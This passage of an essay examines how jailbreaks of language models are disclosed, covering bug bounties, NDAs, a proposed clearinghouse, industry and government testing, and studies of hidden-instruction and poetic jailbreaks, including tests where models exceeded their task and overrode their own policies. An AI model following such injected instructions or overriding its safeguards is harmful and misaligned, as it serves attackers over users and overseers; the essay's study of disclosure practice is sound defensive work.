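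These figures describe written policies, and a company with a good policy may still ignore the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI went to the address that the company's bounty programme gave for problems with its models. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools, which let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the jailbreak behind it. Gleave has better access through FAR.AI's testing work. He reports that the companies listen to him but dispute how severe his findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

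Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to change this system. Their evidence is a handful of their own experiences, which are consistent with an older case that Piao and colleagues cite. In that case, researchers told several companies about a flaw in their commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, opened in 2026, is much closer to the practice in software. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. The programme is a small exception because it covers only one model and one type of harm, but it shows that a leading developer can accept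 publication as the normal outcome of a jailbreak report.

Anthropic has also published a scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. If other developers adopt it, a researcher who reports the same jailbreak to several companies might get comparable ratings.

### Legal risk to researchers

A researcher looking for jailbreaks has to try to make a model produce forbidden outputs, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Sending the developer a signed report then gives it evidence of the breach. Software companies deal with this problem through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules.

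Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. That is roughly a third of all the policies they collected, or a fifth of the 264 companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so it is unclear whether a safe-harbour clause would protect a jailbreaker.

Cattell and colleagues call for legal protection similar to that for good-faith security research, and Longpre and colleagues also consider safe harbours essential. A promise from one company would not be enough for a jailbreak that works on several models, because a company can waive only its own claims. A company also cannot permit what the law forbids. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when the material is synthetic and the holder wants to report it. FLARE-AI therefore does not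 accept such evidence and directs the person reporting it to the appropriate authorities.

Developers reasonably worry that, under a broad safe harbour, an attacker who gets caught could claim to be doing research. Conditions could reduce this risk. Carlini and colleagues obtained permission, extracted no more than they needed, reported promptly and deleted the data. A company could require the last three from everyone. Requiring advance permission is harder to justify, because it would let the company choose who tests its models and which findings become public.

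### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would handle jailbreak reports much as CERT/CC handles reports of software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year from people with verified identities, and grade each report on a standard scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

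Parts of such a clearinghouse already exist. FLARE-AI can route reports to CERT/CC, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. A clearinghouse would connect these arrangements to outside researchers and the public.

A clearinghouse would need the developers' money and cooperation to work, without coming under their control. Developers would help write the severity scale and pay the bounties, and they would also benefit from low severity grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that when a developer grades reports itself, an independent expert should hear appeals and the developer should publish how often it overrules the expert. A clearinghouse could similarly publish its disagreements with developers.

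The clearinghouse would also need a rule for ending embargoes. It would have to try reworded versions of a jailbreak before calling it fixed. With an open-weight model, a longer embargo would not make the trigger any safer to publish, because old copies stay unfixed. Checking identities would help keep out people with bad intentions, but it would also deter researchers who want to stay anonymous for legal reasons. A safe harbour would make that less of a problem.

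The hardest part is getting an unwilling company to act. CERT/CC can pressure a software vendor by setting a publication date, because the vendor knows that attackers will read the advisory. A clearinghouse could not responsibly make the same threat with a jailbreak that helps people build weapons. But it could name the model and report that its developer had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 60 days. Customers and regulators could act on that, and attackers would learn little beyond which model to target.

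## Publishing the mechanism and withholding the trigger

If an advisory names a model but doesn't describe the jailbreak, customers can do little except switch to another model. Some researchers therefore publish the general cause of a failure and withhold the inputs that trigger it. They can still send those inputs to the developer in a private report, under an embargo. Under coordinated disclosure the public normally gets the details eventually, but with this approach the inputs may stay private indefinitely.

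### What defenders can do with the cause

A defender has to stop every input that exploits a weakness, including those nobody has written yet, while an attacker needs only one that works against one target. A defender who reads a description of the cause can work out where a safeguard belongs. The same description still leaves an attacker to find a working input, which they may not manage to do.

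Knowing why an attack works is most useful to companies that build products on someone else's model, because they can't retrain the model but do control the software around it. Without reading any of the hidden sentences, the maker of the CV-scoring tool, for example, could strip out text that is invisible to human readers and stop the tool from approving applications by itself.

One of Schwarz's experiments supports this argument. He gave three commercial models the same disguised, harmless instruction but described the task in two ways. Under one description, the models went beyond the task in 35, 8 and 24 of 100 trials each, while under the other they never did so in 300 trials. A filter that looked for the disguised text would have treated both cases alike and missed the effect of the task description. Schwarz instead recommends that a system treat any text it has converted from another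 form as untrusted and check it again before acting on it. That check would also apply to disguises he didn't test.

The argument is weaker for the model's own developer, which also needs training examples, but a researcher can supply those privately. Withholding the trigger most hurts smaller developers who never receive the private report and customers who want to test whether a fix works. They have to write their own test inputs, which takes skill, and those inputs may miss important cases.

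### How Schwarz tested his 41 patterns

Schwarz's preprint *Unvalidated Trust* is the fullest example of this position. It sorts the 41 risk patterns into seven classes by mechanism. Schwarz tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2) and one local model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. He kept the default settings and started a new session for every trial so that nothing carried over. He generally ran 100 trials per model for experiments with a single exchange and 50 for those with several, because long conversations cost more.

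He never ran any code or plan that a model produced. Instead he scored the text on five measures.

| Score | What it records |
|---|---|
| Decode success | The model correctly reconstructed a hidden or disguised meaning |
| Interpretation escalation | The model went on to write code or an ordered plan that a person could act on |
| Policy override | The model in effect gave itself permission to continue |
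| Policy deviation | The model departed from its stated or expected safety behaviour, with or without a usable plan |
| Refusal | The model understood the request and declined, or offered something safe |

Schwarz did not count vague pseudocode without real tools or commands as escalation. With these scores, he can report how often a model went from interpreting a request to helping with it, without showing readers the help. But a model can write a confident plan that would fail at the first step, so the scores may overstate the practical danger. The five scores also contain less information than they seem to, because in most experiments he recorded a policy override whenever he recorded an escalation.

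Schwarz gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, a range that allows for chance variation between trials. For the model that went beyond its task in 35 of 100 trials, the interval is 26.4% to 44.7%. That is enough to show that the behaviour is common, but the interval is too wide to rank models with similar rates. It also doesn't account for scoring mistakes, and Schwarz describes the scoring inconsistently. He writes in the methods section that two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment and settled their disagreements, but in the limitations section he writes that a program did the scoring. He reports no measure of agreement between reviewers. Perhaps the reviewers were checking the program, but then he could have reported how often they agreed with it.

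Schwarz tested 32 of the 41 patterns and only argued for the other nine. One of those nine, unverified trust between components, is the pattern closest to the paper's title, and related experiments support it only indirectly. The taxonomy's breadth makes the evidence look more complete than it is.

He considers his strongest empirical result to be how much the models differed on the same pattern. He infers that some companies' safeguards already interrupt these failures and that other companies could do the same. This is plausible, but he had no access to the companies' internal systems and could not tell which safeguard made the difference. He also has not measured whether his proposed fixes work. His paper shows that a researcher can describe many failures without revealing what triggers them, but the benefit to defenders is still mostly a prediction.

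### Placeholders and the two sets of materials

In the models' answers, Schwarz replaced anything that would have made the text directly usable, such as the location of a password, with placeholder labels. A second style of marker stands for the abstract parts of a prompt, such as a hidden instruction or a number in a sum.

Schwarz says that a placeholder always marks something he deliberately removed, never something he was unsure of. If he had deleted the sensitive parts without marking them, readers couldn't distinguish what he withheld from what he never established. He also keeps a full record of the replacements so that he can show an authorised reader what each one conceals. When a test prompt contained only a harmless request, he sometimes printed it word for word, so anyone can run it.

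The public materials contain the sanitised prompts, the overall results, the test protocol, the scoring rules and some anonymised transcripts. The restricted set contains the unredacted prompts and answers, along with raw logs of each trial. The logs include timestamps and model version details, which could help another researcher work out whether a company changed its model between two tests. An attacker would gain almost nothing from this information, so Schwarz could probably have published much of it.

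Schwarz says he contacted the affected companies about every failure he observed and sent them structured records of the prompts and responses. He used their channels for feedback on model behaviour, since OpenAI and Google generally don't treat harmful answers alone as security vulnerabilities. The companies, journal editors, peer reviewers, and accredited academic or public-interest laboratories can request the restricted set. Applicants must explain their purpose, how they will protect the material and how long they will keep it. Schwarz grants temporary access, logs it, and watermarks the material so that he can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

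### What a cryptographic commitment proves

Schwarz offers a cryptographic commitment so that a reader who receives the restricted set months later can check whether he has altered it since the experiments. A commitment lets someone lock in the contents of a document without revealing them.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can compute its hash in a moment. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work backwards from the hash to a file they can't guess.

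Suppose a researcher's private log records "35 failures in 100 trials", and she publishes its hash in November. In March she gives the log to a reviewer, who computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If she has changed 35 to 45 since November, the hashes will not match.

A log this short has a weakness, because a curious reader could hash all 101 possible results and see which one matches. To prevent this, the researcher puts a long random number *r* in front of the log *m* and publishes

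*c* = H(*r* ∥ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ∥ means that one item follows the other. She keeps *r* secret until she hands over the log, and the reviewer then needs both to check *c*.

The match proves that the log has not changed since she published the hash, but not that the log was accurate. The hashes would still match if she had invented the trials, scored them badly or left out the ones that contradicted her.

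A hash can only show that the archive hasn't changed since the hash was shared, and Schwarz provides his only on request, to reviewers and affected companies. If he first shares it in June, recipients can't tell whether he changed the archive between the experiments and June. Two recipients could also receive hashes of different archives, and would notice only if they compared them. Printing the hash in the paper would have taken one line, helped no attacker and fixed the archive from the day of publication.

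His watermarks could also interfere with verification. If a watermark changes the files themselves, each recipient's copy has a different hash and none matches the original. He could avoid this by marking a cover page or the software recipients use to view the files. He could also commit to every transcript separately, each with its own random number. If he later decided one transcript was safe to publish, he could then prove it came from the original archive while keeping the others private.

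### ADVERSA

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three commercial models by having another language model attack them in conversations of up to ten rounds. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, reasoning that the exact wording could help attackers without a comparable benefit to research. He released the evaluation code, the conversation logs, and the scores with the reasons for them. Researchers can request the full material from him.

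He told none of the three companies before publishing, because the general techniques were already in the literature and he had found no new technical vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for withholding the prompts. If their exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help a developer test and retrain its model. A company may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that its latest model still fails against it, and a private email would have taken him very little effort.

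In his defence, the companies could not have learned much from his failure rates. He ran only one conversation for each combination of task and model, 15 in all, and he warns readers not to treat any result as a stable property of a model. But the companies could have rerun the prompts as often as they liked.

Owiredu-Ashley also lists the attacking model, which he trained to write such prompts, as part of the open-source infrastructure he releases. A tool that produces triggers belongs at level 4 on the scale of detail. Anyone with the hardware to run the model could generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones protects much less than it first appears to.

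### The study of poetic prompts

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 models would answer harmful requests written as verse. They published the results for each model and type of harm, their scoring criteria, and an outline of how they used a model to turn 1,200 requests from a public benchmark into verse. They withheld the poems for safety reasons and printed a harmless one about baking a cake instead.

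The researchers gave a fuller explanation to the press. According to WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), they considered the verse too dangerous to share and said the technique was "probably easier than one might think". eWeek reported in *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* that they had contacted all the companies before publishing, but only Anthropic responded, saying it was reviewing the findings.

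If many people could write a poem that works as an attack after reading the paper's title, withholding the tested poems does little to help defenders. It does keep those poems from people who would copy an attack but not write their own, and that may be worth doing because some of the requests concerned weapons.

However, the secrecy may not have been complete. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, includes a line of verse that it presents as part of such a prompt. The article mentions 31 systems, while the paper has 25, so the line may come from later tests. Researchers who withhold a trigger from their paper also need to decide what to tell journalists.

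This study is an awkward example of publishing the mechanism, because the researchers write that they had not established which features of a poem cause the failure. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that in December 2025 one of them, Federico Pierucci, still could not say for certain. Readers learned how often the failure happens, which models it affects, and part of the method. A developer can use this to test its own model on verse, but it can't design a fix around an unknown cause.

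### What the remaining text reveals

A paper without the trigger can still help attackers. Schwarz kept the order of the steps in the risky outputs he printed, and a knowledgeable reader may be able to fill in the placeholders. A less knowledgeable one could ask a language model to try. Attackers can sometimes rebuild an attack from its description, and then the placeholders only delay them.

Schwarz answers that other researchers need the sequence to recognise and confirm the mechanism. This is convincing when the sequence is the route an input takes through a system, for example from a document reader to the model and on to an email tool, because a defender who knows the route can put a check between two of its stages. It is much less convincing when the sequence is the steps of a harmful plan that the model wrote. A defender needs to know that the model produced a usable plan, which the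 escalation score already records, but rarely needs to know the order of the steps.

He could therefore have kept the route and reduced each plan to a one-line description. Readers would have had to rely more on his scoring, because they could not see the plans he counted as usable. That drawback seems acceptable if reviewers can inspect the originals.

Harmless examples create a similar problem. A placeholder works well when the danger lies in the item it replaces, such as a password's location. But some jailbreaks depend more on the form of the request than on its subject, and a harmless example may preserve that form completely. Bisconti and colleagues described the structure common to all their handwritten poems next to the one about cake. A second study from the same laboratory, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), disclosed slightly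 more. It withheld the prompts and outputs but printed a template with the harmful part removed, intended to illustrate the attack "without enabling direct reproduction".

They also consider their general description sufficient for qualified professionals. If they are right, it is probably sufficient for qualified attackers too, and the redaction mainly protects against people who lack the skill to write the missing part. This protection has some value because there are far more of those people, but the authors should not assume that it would stop a capable group.

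Before printing a harmless example, an author could ask what a reader would have to change to make it harmful. If changing a single noun would be enough, the example is close to being a trigger, and it would be safer to describe the class of attack in a sentence instead.

### Who gets to see the rest

In all these cases the authors control access to what they withheld. Schwarz decides whether a laboratory's accreditation and safeguards are good enough. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of his two withheld tasks to "verified AI safety researchers", so he decides who qualifies. Such an author has a reason to be generous to friendly colleagues and slow to answer critics. He may also be too trusting, since someone working alone can't easily check the identity of a stranger who asks for a collection of working attacks.

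Schwarz's conditions reduce some of these risks. A written agreement discourages people from passing the material on, and a watermark helps him identify anyone who does, though neither can undo a leak. Editors and peer reviewers are a partial check on favouritism because a journal can refuse to publish the paper if its reviewers don't get the evidence, but a critic who turns up after publication has no such power.

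A third party, such as the CERT Coordination Center or the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, could hold the restricted set instead. It could verify applicants, apply published criteria and hear appeals, and it would remain available if the author changed jobs or lost interest. But a collection of many authors' triggers would attract thieves, so the holder might have to keep the material offline and let reviewers inspect it in person.

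The restrictions also have no obvious end date. Unlike an embargo, a promise to consider requests doesn't expire, so an author may still be restricting access in ten years. By then companies will have removed most of the models he tested from their servers, and much of the reason for secrecy will be gone. The local model in Schwarz's tests is an exception, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Authors could set a date for reviewing each restriction and publish the triggers that no longer work on any model still in use.

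### Whether a loosely stated mechanism can be wrong

A proposed mechanism is useful to science only if some result would count against it. "The system trusts its inputs too much" could explain almost any failure after the fact. If a model follows a hidden instruction, a defender of the claim can say it trusted the instruction, and if it refuses, the defender can say a safeguard intervened. Withholding the trigger makes such a claim even harder to challenge, because a critic who finds no failures may have used the wrong inputs.

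This criticism applies more to some of Schwarz's claims than to others. Some of his patterns come with test conditions, scoring rules and a harmless prompt, so another researcher could check whether the result replicates. The nine untested patterns have no result to reproduce. Even for the tested ones, a failed replication on a hosted model would not be conclusive, because the company may have changed the model since the original test.

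The poetry study raises the same difficulty. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese, calls the study's procedure a "quasi-method" and says the study claimed that the poems kept the exact meaning of the dangerous requests. Readers can't check that claim without the poems. If a poem changed the meaning of a request, a model might have responded to that change rather than to the verse.

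Bisconti and colleagues plan to narrow the explanation with minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one feature. If removing that feature lowers the failure rate, the feature is probably part of the cause, and if the rate stays the same, they can rule the feature out. They could publish the results without publishing the pairs.

However, once a paper identifies exactly which feature defeats a safeguard, attackers know what to put in their prompts. An author who fears this may make a vaguer claim, which is safer to publish but harder to test and less useful to defenders.

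A paper can publish the mechanism without the trigger by stating it as a prediction about a defence. Schwarz could predict that rechecking converted text will cut escalation from, say, 30% of trials to below 5%, while blocking particular phrases will barely change it. A company could test this on its own system with its own inputs. If rechecking made no difference, Schwarz would be wrong about the cause. An attacker who read the prediction would learn mainly which safeguard to expect.

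## The case for keeping findings confidential

Attackers can learn from a published mechanism that a weakness exists and roughly where to look, even if the trigger is withheld. OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept that risk for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pay researchers to find such jailbreaks, on condition that the researchers keep them confidential.

### When one misuse could kill many

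The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* that if a model can help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a single successful attack could cause mass harm. At that scale, even a very small probability matters. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak raises the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 20,000. Although the attack will almost certainly never happen, publication still increases the expected number of deaths by five.

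Severity doesn't settle the matter by itself, because publication can also prevent attacks by getting a flaw fixed sooner. Let *p* be the amount by which publishing raises the chance of an attack, *q* the amount by which it lowers that chance through better defences, *L* the harm an attack would do, and *S* the value of everything else publication achieves, such as scientific progress. Publishing does more harm than good when

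*pL* > *qL* + *S*.

As *L* grows, *S* matters less, and the decision depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*. Someone who believes that only publicity makes developers fix their models could accept that a biological attack would be catastrophic and still conclude that researchers should publish. The case for confidentiality therefore requires a reason to think that *q* is small.

There is a good case for keeping jailbreaks confidential when they could help someone make biological weapons. The developer can work on a fix from a private report, and members of the public can't protect themselves by reading the jailbreak. The probability that someone would misuse a published jailbreak is also probably not zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would use chemical or biological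 weapons. These reports don't show that a jailbreak would be enough, because a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. But a group like this could easily copy a published jailbreak.

Incomplete fixes strengthen the case for confidentiality. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic writes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Its own Constitutional Classifiers are filters that scan what users send and what the model writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking a new version, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out an attack that got full answers to seven of them. If a partial success or a supposedly fixed jailbreak is published, an attacker could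 use it to develop a new jailbreak.

Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because a developer can publish a withheld jailbreak later, but nobody can recall one that is already public.

All this supports withholding triggers, harmful outputs and methods for producing them. It gives much less reason to hide the fact that a model had a serious jailbreak that its developer fixed in June, since an attacker could do very little with that fact. If jailbreaks are as numerous as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, keeping one secret may not lower the risk much.

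### OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed bounties

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

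Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information. The three earlier bounties had the same term: "All prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers apply to join and receive free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest one. They try to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares only with them.

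Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, who else is taking part, or any other information about the programme. Anthropic may itself use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, including accounts of jailbreaks that the people who found them have to keep secret.

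Some of these restrictions are easy to defend. A list of the questions that Anthropic considers most dangerous could show attackers what to ask, and details of a filter could help them evade it. But both companies' terms seem to cover all five levels of detail. A participant who found a universal jailbreak could not even say publicly that one existed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms cover only biology, so a jailbreak that extracted only chemical information would apparently not qualify.

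### Why public programmes leave jailbreaks out

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities. These include prompt injections that take over another person's agent at least half the time, cases in which an agent does something harmful, and flaws that expose OpenAI's confidential information or let users evade a ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people interested in them to its private campaigns.

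For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI requires a report to offer "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This requirement explains why it leaves out serious jailbreaks better than its examples of unwanted ones do, since those are trivial, such as making the model swear or repeat something easily found with a search engine. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the company says it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward requests for general improvements. But a jailbreak may be dangerous because there is no single thing to repair.

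Google gave similar reasons in late 2024 in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It said that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

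The first reason is unconvincing for weapons, because the victims would be outside the session. The second is a real administrative problem, but Google could solve it by paying for each new class of jailbreak. The third is the most serious, and it also supports confidentiality, since publishing a jailbreak is riskier when similar ones will remain. However, it doesn't justify refusing reports. Google accepts that jailbreaks cause harm, and said in the same post that it planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

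Google kept the exclusion when it launched an AI reward programme in October 2025. It told researchers that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later found these tools inadequate.

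For the flaws it does accept, Google requires researchers to give reasonable notice before they publish but does not try to control what they disclose. It sums up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". A researcher with a jailbreak for a Google model doesn't have to sign anything, but also has no good way to report it privately. This may lead to more public jailbreaks than a closed bounty would.

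### Sharing between developers

A confidential finding can still reach other companies. Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as a group trying to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

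The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged all three, including whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It plans to share some tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly" with the wider safety community.

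A company can learn far more from jailbreaks shared through the Forum than from a redacted paper. A developer that receives a hundred working jailbreaks can run them all on its own model the same day and train against those that succeed. But the Forum doesn't report how many jailbreaks its members have shared, how often a shared jailbreak worked on a second company's model, or how many fixes followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare this kind of sharing to carmakers sharing crash data from self-driving cars. They want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, and such totals would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

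The Forum's limited membership is a more serious problem. The CERT Coordination Center notified seven companies about the two jailbreaks it handled in 2025, and three of them (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X) are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Although each new recipient makes a leak more likely, companies can't fix a jailbreak they don't know about.

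### What government testers see

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), test unreleased safeguards in private. Both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and the companies described some of the results in September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its team first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

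Work on the biological safeguards took longer. AISI began testing them in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, adjusted how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters. OpenAI writes that by the end AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and that its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finding one. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns.

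AISI could work this way because it had far more access than an outside researcher would. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including to the scores that the company's filters gave each attempt. Anthropic gives no totals, but says it patched one group of weaknesses and redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak, instead of blocking only that attack. When it published the post, it was still using another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences.

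Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies that the institutes were testing. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute confirms that it had access to non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, though it also endorses the claim that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements". The two governments would probably have objected if the companies' accounts were false. But readers can't tell how many of AISI's reports OpenAI resolved, or what the companies chose to leave out.

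The results are good evidence that private testing finds flaws and gets them fixed, but weaker evidence for permanent secrecy. The institutes were effective because they had deep access and could talk to the engineers, and a company would not offer that access without confidentiality during the work. Confidentiality during the work still allows it to be described afterwards. Both companies did this, and Anthropic named the general type of each attack.

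### Objections to the agreements

Unlike an embargo, the bounties' NDAs have no published end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can stop someone from releasing a jailbreak before it is fixed, but they think the current ones mainly protect the companies' reputations. Anthropic's only stated reason for its agreement is to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI gives no reason in its terms.

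The companies could reply that a fix rarely stops a jailbreak completely, since a reworded version may still work. This is a good reason to keep the prompt secret for a long time, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't report that a jailbreak existed and how long the fix took.

A second problem arises when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher in OpenAI's programme finds that her jailbreak also works on Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the agreements would let her tell Anthropic, and they say the terms prevent her from telling a government. She could ask OpenAI for permission, but then OpenAI would decide whether a competitor learns about a danger to the public. OpenAI might share the jailbreak through the Forum, but sharing there is voluntary and she may never find out whether it did.

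The developers also grade the reports. Anthropic judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric, and OpenAI pays for partial successes at its discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one developer may hardly react to a jailbreak that another would put in its top category. They also point out that companies advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack. The rewards are tiny compared with the companies' revenue, so reputation is probably the stronger incentive.

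A developer could object that a public rubric for biology would reveal which details are most useful to a weapon-maker. This concern is fair for the model answers but less so for the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that a biosecurity specialist could tell whether a submission qualifies.

Secrecy is worse for researchers when the company also grades their submissions. If OpenAI rejects a submission, its confidentiality terms still cover the prompt and the finding, so the researcher gets neither the money nor the right to publish. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, commenters on the forum Hacker News raised this problem about the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in this kind of testing thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization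 what's wrong with them", possibly without earning anything.

For some people, $50,000 is enough to accept an NDA. Others have careers that depend on publishing, or object to the terms on principle. Without them, a programme will find fewer jailbreaks, and the developer may wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that its safeguard is strong. Some of those who stay out will post their findings online, which the NDA was meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

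### Narrower agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the NDAs but narrow them. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could publish a high-level account of their work once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. They could also notify governments, and other developers whose models had the same flaw, without asking permission. Developers could adopt these terms without waiting for an independent clearinghouse.

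The proposal would keep the most dangerous material confidential indefinitely, and it would require little that the companies haven't already done elsewhere. Anthropic allows publication under its cyber jailbreak programme, and its post about the government testers is the kind of high-level account that bounty participants can't publish without the company's consent.

"High-level" needs a more exact definition, though. On the scale of detail, prompts and outputs are level 5, and a method for writing new prompts is level 4. A researcher could obey a ban on publishing full prompts and still publish a method for writing them, so the agreement should cover methods too.

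The proposed time limit is also risky if the developer hasn't managed to fix the jailbreak by then, because a description of the mechanism could help a skilled attacker exploit the model. The agreement could instead allow disclosure in two stages. When the period ends, the researcher could name the model and say that it has an unfixed universal jailbreak for biological questions. She could describe the mechanism only after the developer, or preferably an independent tester, had tried reworded versions of the jailbreak and found that they no longer worked.

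## Where an evaluation report becomes attack guidance

If an agreement lets researchers publish a high-level account of a jailbreak but bans attack guidance, someone has to distinguish the two. An evaluation report describes how often a system fails and how serious the failures are, while attack guidance helps readers cause them. Many documents do both. An author or a company could classify a document by the author's intent, whether it contains working inputs, how much it would help a reader carry out an attack, or whether a fix exists, but each of these tests misclassifies some documents.

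### The author's intent

Zou and colleagues published their attack so that people would understand the danger. Their paper is an evaluation if judged by intent, even though its code provided almost everything an attacker needed.

Judging a report by its writer's intent can also make a useful warning look like attack guidance. Suppose a customer with a grudge against a bank posts that its chatbot sometimes reveals other people's balances, but doesn't say how to make it do so. He wants to embarrass the bank, but other customers need the warning and a thief learns little from it.

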